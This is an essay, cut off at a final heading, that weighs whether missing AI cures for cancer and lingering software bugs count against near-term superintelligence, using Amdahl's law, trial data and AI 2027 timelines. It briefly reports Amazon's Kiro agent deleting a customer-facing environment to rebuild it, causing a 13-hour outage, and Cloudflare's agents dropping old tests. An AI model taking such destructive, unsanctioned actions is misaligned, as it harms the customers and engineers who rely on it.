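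Protein folding is a good test case for Kelly's view, because he quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves it in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, as NDTV notes in *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. Biologists had struggled with the problem for decades, so computation achieved more than Kelly's argument would suggest. Thinking can replace many further experiments when enough data exists, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years.

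In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that medicine mostly lacks such data. He points out that AI systems learned to write and draw from billions of examples of writing and art, not just from papers about them. Nobody has a similar collection of measurements that follows human bodies in molecular detail over many years, and privacy laws would make one hard to assemble. The systems also improved because people could judge a picture or a paragraph in seconds, whereas a drug's side effects may take decades to appear. Miller guesses that scientists have 0.01 percent of the data they would need to cure ageing, but he doesn't say how he got that figure.

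One commenter replied that a superintelligence could collect the data itself by running trillions of tiny experiments on chips, studying genetically altered zebrafish that develop cancer in two to four weeks, or simulating the body from its atoms up. Miller doubts that anyone could simulate biology this way, because biology involves too many processes on very different scales.

The disagreement is about whether fast substitutes for patients can predict what will happen to patients. Current substitutes often can't, since many drugs that work in animals fail in people. Amodei hopes AI will help build better ones. Narasimhan says regulators would require less testing only if they were convinced such predictions were reliable, and he thinks long trials will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

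Kelly argues that checking a simulation against real bodies would take years. That is true of new treatments, but researchers could test a prediction system much faster on drugs that companies have already tried in people. They would have to use unpublished results, because the system might have memorized published ones. If it could reliably distinguish the drugs that succeeded from those that failed, that would be strong evidence, even before any new cure, that Kelly and Miller are too pessimistic.

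Other obstacles have nothing to do with knowledge. Emilia Javorsky, the Future of Life Institute physician who pointed out how few AI drugs have reached patients, discusses them in her essay *AI vs Cancer*. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her view that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit medicine more than a lack of intelligence does. Marcus repeats her example of tanespimycin, a drug that was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, which made further investment hard to justify. A brilliant chemist might have found an easier way to make it, but could not have extended the patent. Marcus agrees with most of her essay, but thinks better algorithms would help more, and are further away, than she suggests.

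Mukunda, who argues that AI's power depends on fast, clear feedback, compares AI to the Manhattan Project. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost, while factories for uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. He also cites the race to build an aeroplane in 1903. Samuel Langley had government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The brothers had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built a plane that the pilot could constantly correct.

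The Wright brothers are the better example because they succeeded by finding a faster way to get feedback, and finding one takes intelligence. The Manhattan Project figures measure what the scientists cost, not how much they contributed. Better physicists might have designed a bomb that needed less uranium, which would have made the factories cheaper. Mukunda partly accepts this point for medicine, writing that intelligence "might improve your hit rate" even though it can't make living systems respond faster.

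The journalist Kelsey Piper also doubts that AI will cure cancer, because so much of the work is hard to check, though she expects it to transform much else (Demsas 2026, *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*).

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years of thinking and 8 years of experiments, trials and review. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those 4 years shrink to 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The medicine then takes 8.04 years, so the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast. Speeding up the thinking further could save at most the remaining two weeks.

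Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the step that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. In the example, p is one third and s is 100. For the whole process to become ten times faster, thinking would have to take up at least 90 percent of the original time, no matter how fast it became. If thinking takes a third of the time, Amodei's tenfold acceleration can't come from faster thinking alone.

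The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about whole economies. He calls tasks "weak links" when production needs all of them and can't easily replace one with more of another. Even if machines did some tasks almost without limit, the remaining tasks would limit total output. In one simple version, output is a weighted harmonic mean of the tasks, which gives the same formula as Amdahl's. If a task with a weight of one third became unlimited, output would rise by only half.

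But Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps stay the same, and better thinking could change them. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a system that chose better candidates would prevent a lot of wasted work. Raising the success rate from 5 to 20 percent would cut the average number of candidates a company has to try for each approval from 20 to 5. This also fits Jones's idea that strengthening the weakest link helps most. In drug development the weakest link is arguably knowing which targets matter, since most drugs fail in Phase 2.

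How much time this saves depends on whether a company tests its candidates one at a time or all at once. If it tested them one at a time and each took the full period, it would need 20 candidates at 12 years each without AI, or 240 years on average. With AI, it would need 5 candidates at 8.04 years each, or about 40 years, which is six times as fast. If it could test all its candidates at once, the first approval would still take 8.04 years with AI, though it would cost far less.

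Real research falls between these cases. Companies test many drugs at once, but they also learn from each failure before designing the next. Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so fewer rounds would be needed. If he is right, the time saved would be greater than the 1.5 in the simple example.

A fourfold improvement in success rates would still be very hard to achieve. Rawat cites Alex Devereson, a McKinsey partner, who says that about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from unintended effects in the body, which are hard for current AI models to predict. At recent success rates of 28 percent for Phase 2 and 55 percent for Phase 3, about 15 percent of drugs pass both. If AI predicted all the failures from unintended effects and companies never tested those drugs, that share would rise to about 21 percent. Most of the remaining failures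 would be drugs that didn't work.

Marcus suggests that many drugs probably fail because they help only some patients and researchers don't know which ones. If AI could identify those patients in advance, trials could be smaller and some drugs that now fail would succeed. Narasimhan hopes for a more modest gain from all such improvements, with the approval rate for drugs tested in people rising from 8 percent to 12 percent. Companies would then have to test an average of about 8 drugs in people for each approval, instead of 12.5.

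AI can also reduce cancer deaths without anyone having to design and test a new drug. Demsas notes that almost everyone with breast cancer survives at least five years if doctors find it before it spreads, compared with about a third of people whose cancer has spread to distant organs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because finding a tumour earlier lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same date. But she also cites a large trial, MASAI, in which AI software that reads breast scans contributed to a 12 percent reduction in cancers that appear between screenings.

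### AI at the laboratory bench

Some of the eight slow years are spent on work done by hand, so the time AI could save depends partly on whether it can help people do that work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills, but its results are also relevant to medical research.

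A trial in the summer of 2025 gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The main test was a sequence of three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

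Only 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. In that task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

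The participants' accounts suggest why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The AI models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and a beginner couldn't tell that they were wrong.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect, and about a 64 percent chance of finding no significant difference. If AI had no effect, the chance of that finding was at least 95 percent. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely would lower their belief in the benefit from 50 percent to about 40 percent after this result.

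*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials that were even smaller. One, with 8 people, found no evidence that AI helped. In the other, with 10 people, the AI group seemed to do better, but the trial was too small to be sure.

AI has helped novices much more when they work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks, and AI made them about four times as accurate. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. The gap is what one would expect if lack of knowledge is the main obstacle in computer work but not in hands-on work.

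We can't infer much about experts from this trial. An experienced biologist can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question, and drug companies already employ people who know how to grow cells. Hong and colleagues note that AI systems seem to have sped up the work of trained researchers in other experiments. The trial also didn't test whether AI can come up with good ideas, because the participants were trying to carry out procedures that biologists already knew.

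The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The newest models it included were GPT-5, which arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the final week. That was more than a year before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has published a similar trial with later models, so we don't know whether their progress in mathematics has made them more useful in the laboratory.

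### Consequences for both sides

Bottlenecks explain the lack of cures so far, but they also make quick cures less likely in future. Suppose nobody, however intelligent, can develop a cure in less than eight years. Then the lack of a cure in December 2026 is no evidence against the abilities of a system released in December 2025. But a superintelligence that arrived in December 2031 couldn't deliver its first cure before December 2039, three years after Amodei's deadline.

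If the minimum is one year, as Amodei believes it could be for an extremely effective drug, a superintelligence that arrived in December 2031 might deliver a cure by the end of 2032. On that assumption, a system from December 2025 has also had enough time, so the lack of a cure is evidence that it wasn't good enough. Amodei can accept this, because he doesn't have to claim that the systems of 2025 were powerful AI. But people who think those systems were already superintelligent, as Noah Smith does, have to say either that cures take many years after superintelligence arrives or that the kind of superintelligence they mean isn't very good at medicine.

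Sceptics face a similar choice. Kelly's argument is a good reason to doubt Amodei's promise, but anyone who accepts it should expect no cures for years even after superintelligence arrives. Kelly predicts that people will look back and realise that superintelligence came without most of the benefits they had expected it to bring immediately. A sceptic who agrees with him can't treat the lack of a cure as a sign that superintelligence is far away.

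The absence of a cure is more informative once a predicted date for it has passed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in April 2025 that AI could help cure all diseases, perhaps within the next decade. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might cure most major diseases in five to ten years, according to Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA*. Neither deadline had passed by December 2026, so the lack of a cure didn't yet contradict either prediction.

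The absence of cures will count for much more in November 2036 if powerful AI has existed for at least five years by then. Suppose someone initially thought Amodei and Kelly were equally likely to be right about the limits, and gave cures for most cancers by that date an 80 percent chance if Amodei was right and a 10 percent chance if Kelly was. If the cures haven't come, their confidence in Amodei's view should fall from 50 percent to about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but the more confidently a view predicts cures, the more their absence counts against it.

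We can start checking the prediction that cancer will be a relic by 2036 before then. Drugs usually take about seven years to go from the start of trials to approval, so the ones that would fulfill the prediction would have to enter trials by about the end of 2029. Even at imatinib's pace, they would have to enter trials by late 2033.

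## Judging what faulty software shows

Software should be a better test of AI's present ability than cures are, because it needs no clinical trials. AI companies can also use their best models, including unreleased ones, on their own products.

But AI also increases the amount of software. If it triples the code a company writes and halves the faults per thousand lines, the company's products will contain 50 percent more faults, even though the code is better. We can learn something from a bug only if we know something about why it wasn't removed.

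### Two bugs in Anthropic's products

In early 2026, Claude's website erased the first words of paying customers who started typing as soon as it opened. The page displayed the text box before it had loaded the customer's subscription details, then reset the box when the details arrived about a second later. Orosz (2026) explains in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that this happened to every paying customer on every visit, at a time when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was generating about 80 percent of the company's code. Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained publicly in March, and the bug was gone three days later.

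Orosz assumes that Claude Code wrote much of the website, which is likely, though outsiders can't check. The quick repair suggests that the bug was easy to fix and that Anthropic hadn't noticed it. An automated test that waited for the page to finish loading before typing would have missed it too. The bug therefore suggests that AI wasn't finding such faults unprompted, or that nobody had told it to look, but it doesn't show that AI can't repair them.

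Claude Code itself had a more persistent fault. It runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and for months the screen flashed and jumped as it updated, which Anthropic knew. Analytics India Magazine reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic explained the cause in December 2025. An ordinary terminal program prints its output and exits, but Claude Code redraws its display dozens of times a second, and terminals handle frequent redrawing badly once the text is longer than the window.

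An update that month, version 2.0.72, seemed to fix the flicker, to the surprise of the developer who blogs as steipete. A user later complained that Anthropic had withdrawn a fix in December and then said nothing more. On 21 January 2026, an Anthropic engineer wrote in a Hacker News discussion, *Claude Chill* (behnamoh, 2026), that the company had rewritten its display system from scratch and released it to everyone. About a third of sessions still flickered at least once. On 1 April, Anthropic added an optional mode that removed most of the remaining flicker, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic's documentation now describes a full-screen display that Claude Code may offer at startup to people still using the older one.

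Neglect doesn't explain this case well, since the engineer wrote in January that the repair had "taken longer than any of us wanted". The repair was hard partly because Anthropic's engineers also had to get changes accepted into other people's terminal software. steipete points out that the problem isn't easy and that rival tools flickered too. Still, a company that had a programmer far better than any human would probably have finished sooner, so the flicker is decent evidence that Anthropic had no such programmer that winter.

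### Cheap code and clumsy apps

Drew Breunig asked in *Why is Claude an Electron App?* (February 2026) why Anthropic hadn't used its coding agents to build a better desktop app. Electron lets programmers write one program with web technology and ship it for Windows, Mac and Linux. Such programs are large and often slow. A native app, written for a single operating system, usually runs better, but the company then needs a separate app for each system. If AI has made code cheap, building several apps should no longer be much of an obstacle.

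Breunig answered that agents are very good at the first 90 percent of a project but then struggle with unusual cases and long-term support. He cited a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run) that Anthropic had built with a group of agents for $20,000. It quickly passed most of its tests, but the person running the project couldn't remove several of its limitations because fixes and new features kept breaking things that already worked. Breunig found the compiler impressive but "largely unusable".

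Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that the app used Electron because some of its engineers had worked on Electron and preferred it, and because shared code kept the web and desktop versions alike. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, found the Mac app still using Electron in July and blamed the engineers' preference. He rejected the idea that AI couldn't build a native version, because he knew several people who had built excellent native Mac apps with Claude Code. In *Claude is an Electron App because we've lost native*, tonsky argues that native apps have little left to offer and that Electron had become popular before language models arrived.

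If Gruber or tonsky is right, the app mainly reflects human taste. But as Breunig points out, three separate apps are harder to support because they have about three times as many places for bugs. An AI system that could maintain all three without help would remove most of that extra work. Anthropic's choice suggests that it had no such system in the first half of 2026, although it might have made the same choice as a matter of taste even if it had one.

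### The missing flood of new software

*Where's the Shovelware?*, by the programmer Mike Judge (September 2025), makes a broader version of the argument. Shovelware is cheap software produced in bulk. Judge reasoned that if AI had made programmers extraordinarily productive, there should be "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", an online shop for computer games. His figures showed no surge in new software of any kind.

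Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools had become useful. Most later counts support Searls. Santo (2026), who had found Judge's question compelling, reported in *The shovelware cometh* that by February 2026 posts announcing new projects on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had more than doubled in a year. TechSpot (2026) reported that Apple's App Store gained almost 560,000 new apps between January and June 2026, compared with about 600,000 in all of 2025. ITWeb's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* put the total for Apple's and Google's stores together at nearly 1.3 million, double the figure for the first half of 2025.

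PyPI is the main collection of shared code for the Python language. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds no visible change in the growth of new packages there after ChatGPT's release, apart from bursts of spam and malware.

The flood of new apps that Judge couldn't find had therefore appeared in the app stores within a year. His observation was reasonable evidence about the tools of early 2025 but a bad basis for predicting 2026. The same is true of Cole Wyeth's observation in February 2025 that AI had not produced theorems.

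Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that downloads from the App Store grew by only 2 percent in the first half of 2026. TechSpot adds that people with little or no coding experience are behind much of the surge in new apps, and that many of the apps don't work as advertised. The slow growth in downloads doesn't prove that the new apps are bad, however. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so downloads probably wouldn't have doubled even if every new app had been excellent.

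### What developers produce with AI

The best-known trial of AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (Dubach gives a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

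In February 2026, METR (2026) updated these figures with a larger group of 57 developers. Returning participants needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though the plausible range for both groups still included a slowdown. The real gain could be larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

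Developers judge their own speed badly, so counts of finished work are more useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results should be better than most companies could expect.

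Among the 564 developers with enough data, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109 percent, from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods, which compared new users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average increases of 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

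The usual measures of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests at the end of the period, down from 91 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. But these measures are crude, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it did harm. The vanishing text on Claude's website would not have shown up in them.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimate that developers who use every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, write 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would without them. These developers also make 180 percent more commits, which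 are saved sets of changes, but work on only 50 percent more projects and publish only 30 percent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that each stage still requires. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at a low 0.25. At that elasticity, if code and human effort count equally at one stage of production, doubling the code raises that stage's output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

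### Faults and outages

Data on reliability are more worrying than the results from He and colleagues' company. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay by a sceptical programmer, cites two industry reports that enthusiasts often recommend. Google's survey-based 2025 DORA report found that teams using AI delivered software faster but had to make urgent repairs more often. CircleCI, a company that automatically tests code changes, reported in 2026 that only 70.8 percent of attempts to add changes to the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. Teams also took 13 percent longer to recover when the main version broke.

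A company that makes five such changes a day would have one failure every two days at CircleCI's recommended success rate of 90 percent, and three at 70 percent. But many of these failures are faults that automatic tests caught before any customer saw them, so the success rate is a better measure of wasted effort than of the quality of finished products.

Amazon has had faults that did reach customers. In March 2026 it called engineers from its online shop to a meeting about a series of outages, and an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the causes, according to Financial Times reporting that Orosz quotes. The company told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business had let an AI agent called Kiro alter a system that customers used to calculate costs. Kiro deleted the system's environment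 to rebuild it, which interrupted service for 13 hours. Orosz blames the engineers for giving the agent too much freedom. They were responsible, but a skilled human engineer given the same freedom probably would not have deleted the environment.

Security is another weak point. ITWeb describes an analysis of more than 9,000 open-source apps written by AI, which found that nine in ten had at least one vulnerability. Without the same figure for human-written apps, we can't tell how much worse this is than normal. A second result in the article is easier to interpret. Of the programs written by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 57 percent worked but only 11.8 percent were secure.

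### Why the bugs survive

One explanation for the remaining bugs is that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. If so, we would expect unreviewed changes and overworked reviewers, and He and colleagues found both. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while automated tools reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent. Many of the remaining human reviewers approved changes without comment. Apple has a similar problem. Just under 500 employees handle about 378,000 app submissions a week, according to the German article *KI-App-Flut*, which would leave each reviewer about three minutes per submission in a 40-hour week.

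Code review is a much weaker excuse for AI than clinical trials are, because reading code and spotting mistakes is intellectual work that a superintelligent programmer could do. If people still check what AI writes, either AI isn't reliable enough yet or people are being too cautious. Data from He and colleagues give some support to the idea that people are too cautious, since the company handed much of its reviewing to AI without any rise in the share of changes that were reversed. Amazon's experience supports the other explanation, that AI isn't reliable enough yet.

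Companies may also care more about new features than about repairs. If so, easy bugs should last until somebody complains and then disappear quickly, as happened on Claude's website. Orosz thinks this is sensible business for Anthropic. It built Claude Cowork, an assistant for office documents, in ten days, and Microsoft needed two or three months to respond with a similar product. A company that far ahead can tolerate some bugs. But a preference for new features doesn't explain the flicker, which Anthropic worked on for months. It also fits poorly with the results from the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug-fix pull requests per developer and a 2.1-fold rise in those for new features. The company was clearly fixing plenty of bugs, although AI may have just introduced some of them.

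If AI's capability is uneven, by contrast, we should expect it to do well where tests can detect its mistakes and badly where they show up only in use. The gap between working programs and secure ones fits this prediction, since it is easier to check that a program does what its user asked than to check that no attacker can misuse it. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes another case that fits. Cloudflare, an internet services company, used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and had other agents review the work. The first public version couldn't run the basic default application and had serious security holes. The agents had copied tests for the main features but left out some old ones that guarded against rare failures.

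Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, offered an explanation long before these tools existed. His essay *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools people use, and essential ones, which come from the nature of the software. Managing a computer's memory by hand is accidental, because some languages do it automatically. Deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together is essential. Brooks argued that eliminating all the accidental work wouldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless it had taken up more than nine tenths of their effort.

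Amdahl's law applies here too. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks suggested that writing code takes only a sixth of the time in a software project. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only 1.2 times as fast. *Let's talk about LLMs* uses Brooks's reasoning to argue that language models can't bring a tenfold improvement.

The measured gains are modest, as Brooks would predict, but slightly above the maximum his figure implies. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for releases is 1.3, and He and colleagues' main estimate for pull requests is 1.46. The difference may arise because coding takes more than a sixth of the time in modern projects, or because AI already helps with testing and design. A pull request is also only part of a project. Brooks assumed that people would do the essential part of the work, which is a more serious problem when applying his argument to superintelligence.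 A system better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work would also be better at deciding what a program should do. His distinction helps explain why the gains were small up to spring 2026, when He and colleagues' data end, but it doesn't set a limit on what AI will do by 2031.

### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and testing programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. In 2026 he had Claude translate it into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

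Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, with two other AI reviews checking each set of changes for mistakes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At first, none of the new code would compile into a working program, but Claude fixed the roughly 1,600 errors responsible in about 12 hours. The whole effort took 11 days, most of which Sumner spent reading the output and adjusting the instructions. He had expected the experiment to fail until a high share of Bun's existing tests began to pass, according to his account as quoted by Willison (2026).

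On 19 July Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code, which relies on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files inside it. He concluded that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices.

Claude's port of Bun to Rust is evidence against the claim that AI can't produce large, working software, but the task suited AI unusually well. Bun's tests contained about a million checks and didn't depend on the language of the code, so Claude could use them to check whether the Rust version behaved like the old one. The design also already existed, which made most of the difficulty accidental in Brooks's sense. Cloudflare's agents were also rebuilding existing software, but their tests had gaps and the first result was poor. Better tests may not explain the whole difference, because Cloudflare presumably lacked the unreleased model that Sumner used.

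Older projects generally lack tests as thorough as Bun's. This may be one reason AI raised output at the company He and colleagues studied by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones. The 12 percent gain was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The newer collections also used more modern technology, which could explain the gap just as well.

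AI is good at finding some faults that human testers missed, as the rise in security reports for cURL and OpenSSL in 2026 showed. More reports can make software look worse even as it gets safer, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them. Users benefit only after maintainers have checked the reports and fixed the flaws, and a surge in reports gives maintainers more to check.

Bun and the security reports contradict the simple claim that AI is bad at software, but the website bug and Amazon's outages are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can leave AI in charge of software. Uneven capability explains both better than the alternatives do. It also implies that today's AI is still well short of superintelligence in a field where it has had every advantage. How quickly that could change depends partly on how much better AI gets at doing AI research.

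### A video app as evidence

A related argument is based on which products AI companies choose to make. In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company which expected its technology to soon run large parts of the economy wouldn't be trying to "make a quick buck selling ads" alongside fake videos. He also pointed to Sam Altman's suggestion that ChatGPT might offer erotica to adults. Newport concluded that OpenAI had realised its technology wasn't powerful enough to transform the world all at once.

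The obvious reply is that a company which expects superintelligence still has to pay for computers until it arrives, and entertainment is one way to raise the money. This reply is weaker if the app loses money. Newport noted that the videos were expensive to produce, and one of his readers asked how an unprofitable app could be a cash grab. People who debated the question elsewhere suggested that OpenAI might instead want to own an app that people use for everything, or to protect itself in case superintelligence takes decades. They also discussed the company's AI web browser, which could supply data for training agents. Collecting that data would fit a company still aiming at superintelligence.

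The wish for protection would partly support Newport, because only a company with some doubts needs it. But a company that thought superintelligence 60 percent likely within five years could still sensibly prepare for the other 40 percent. Large companies also do many things at once, and the people who build a video app might not otherwise be improving the most advanced models.

Newport also has to infer what executives believe from a product, and then what AI can do from those beliefs. Executives know more than outsiders about their unreleased systems, so a real loss of confidence would be informative, but an app is weak evidence of one. Less than a year after Sora's release, for example, the same company announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

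## Finding signs that would come earlier

People who expect superintelligence soon expect AI to take over AI research, become superintelligent as a result, and only then transform medicine. If events happen in that order, a cure for cancer would come after superintelligence, so its absence today isn't surprising.

### The order of events in AI 2027

The best-known version of this story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster. In March 2027 it has a system that codes better than any human, and by September it has one that is also better at AI research. Superintelligence follows within months. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, cures for many diseases arrive in 2029.

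A believer in this scenario would have expected no cure by December 2026, so the lack of one isn't evidence against it. The order of events is also plausible, because a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for patients, regulators or customers. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, similarly argues that slow adoption in the wider economy needn't mean slow progress towards human-level AI, provided that the same obstacles aren't holding up AI development itself.

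But people can use this reply to excuse any absence of breakthroughs. Somebody who wrongly expected superintelligence in 2031 could say every year until then that AI was about to automate research and that cures would come afterwards. The reply deserves weight only if the person giving it names signs that should come earlier and would lower their estimate if those signs failed to appear.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did name some earlier signs. In February 2026 he and Eli Lifland compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, according to the company blog Apolo, and that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had expected. This was a reason to doubt superintelligence by the end of 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt it by 2031. At 65 percent of the predicted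 pace, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 become 49, ending in May 2029.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* gives a longer list of signs. Its author expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026 if human-level AI were only a few years away. The signs included agents that could work for hours on tasks without clear right answers, use of AI by ordinary workers as well as enthusiasts, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably one that let models keep learning from experience. By December 2026, AI had done very well where people can check its work, but learning from experience remained a problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), even Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities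 and that this makes them less productive.

### Slow adoption in the past

The slow adoption of electric motors gives the reply some support. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They supplied about half by 1920. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

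Computers were slow to show results too. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains part of this delay. Suppose a firm with 100 workers buys computers and asks 10 of them to spend a year redesigning how it operates. Official statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output, so the firm appears to produce 10 percent less with the same staff. Later the redesign helps it produce more, and its productivity appears to jump because the statistics missed the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after counting the hidden investment related to computers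 and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures.

These cases show that a powerful technology can go decades without large visible effects, but not that a technology without visible effects is powerful. Historians study the electric motor because it succeeded, while many other inventions had little effect at first and little later. An engineer in the 1880s could measure what a motor did long before productivity statistics changed. We need similarly direct evidence about AI.

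The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world gradually because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think developers learn to make AI reliable partly from real-world use, so slow adoption delays the technology as well as its benefits. Genewein and colleagues summarise this prospect as AI whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

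Their argument is convincing about hospitals, but less so about research inside AI companies, where staff can use the newest models with few obstacles. If AI can improve AI without much outside help, superintelligence could arrive while most businesses are still working out how to use the previous generation of models.

Noah Smith, who thinks superintelligence is already here, also doubts that adoption has to be gradual. He argues on Noahpinion that people generally adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be worth the cost, and that productivity then rises in a burst where it is adopted. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. This fits David's figures, because the national total still rises slowly if each factory changes quickly but at a different time. If he is right, low adoption is also hard to interpret, because hospitals might use AI very little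 whether it is almost worth the cost or nowhere near it.

### Time horizons and capability indices

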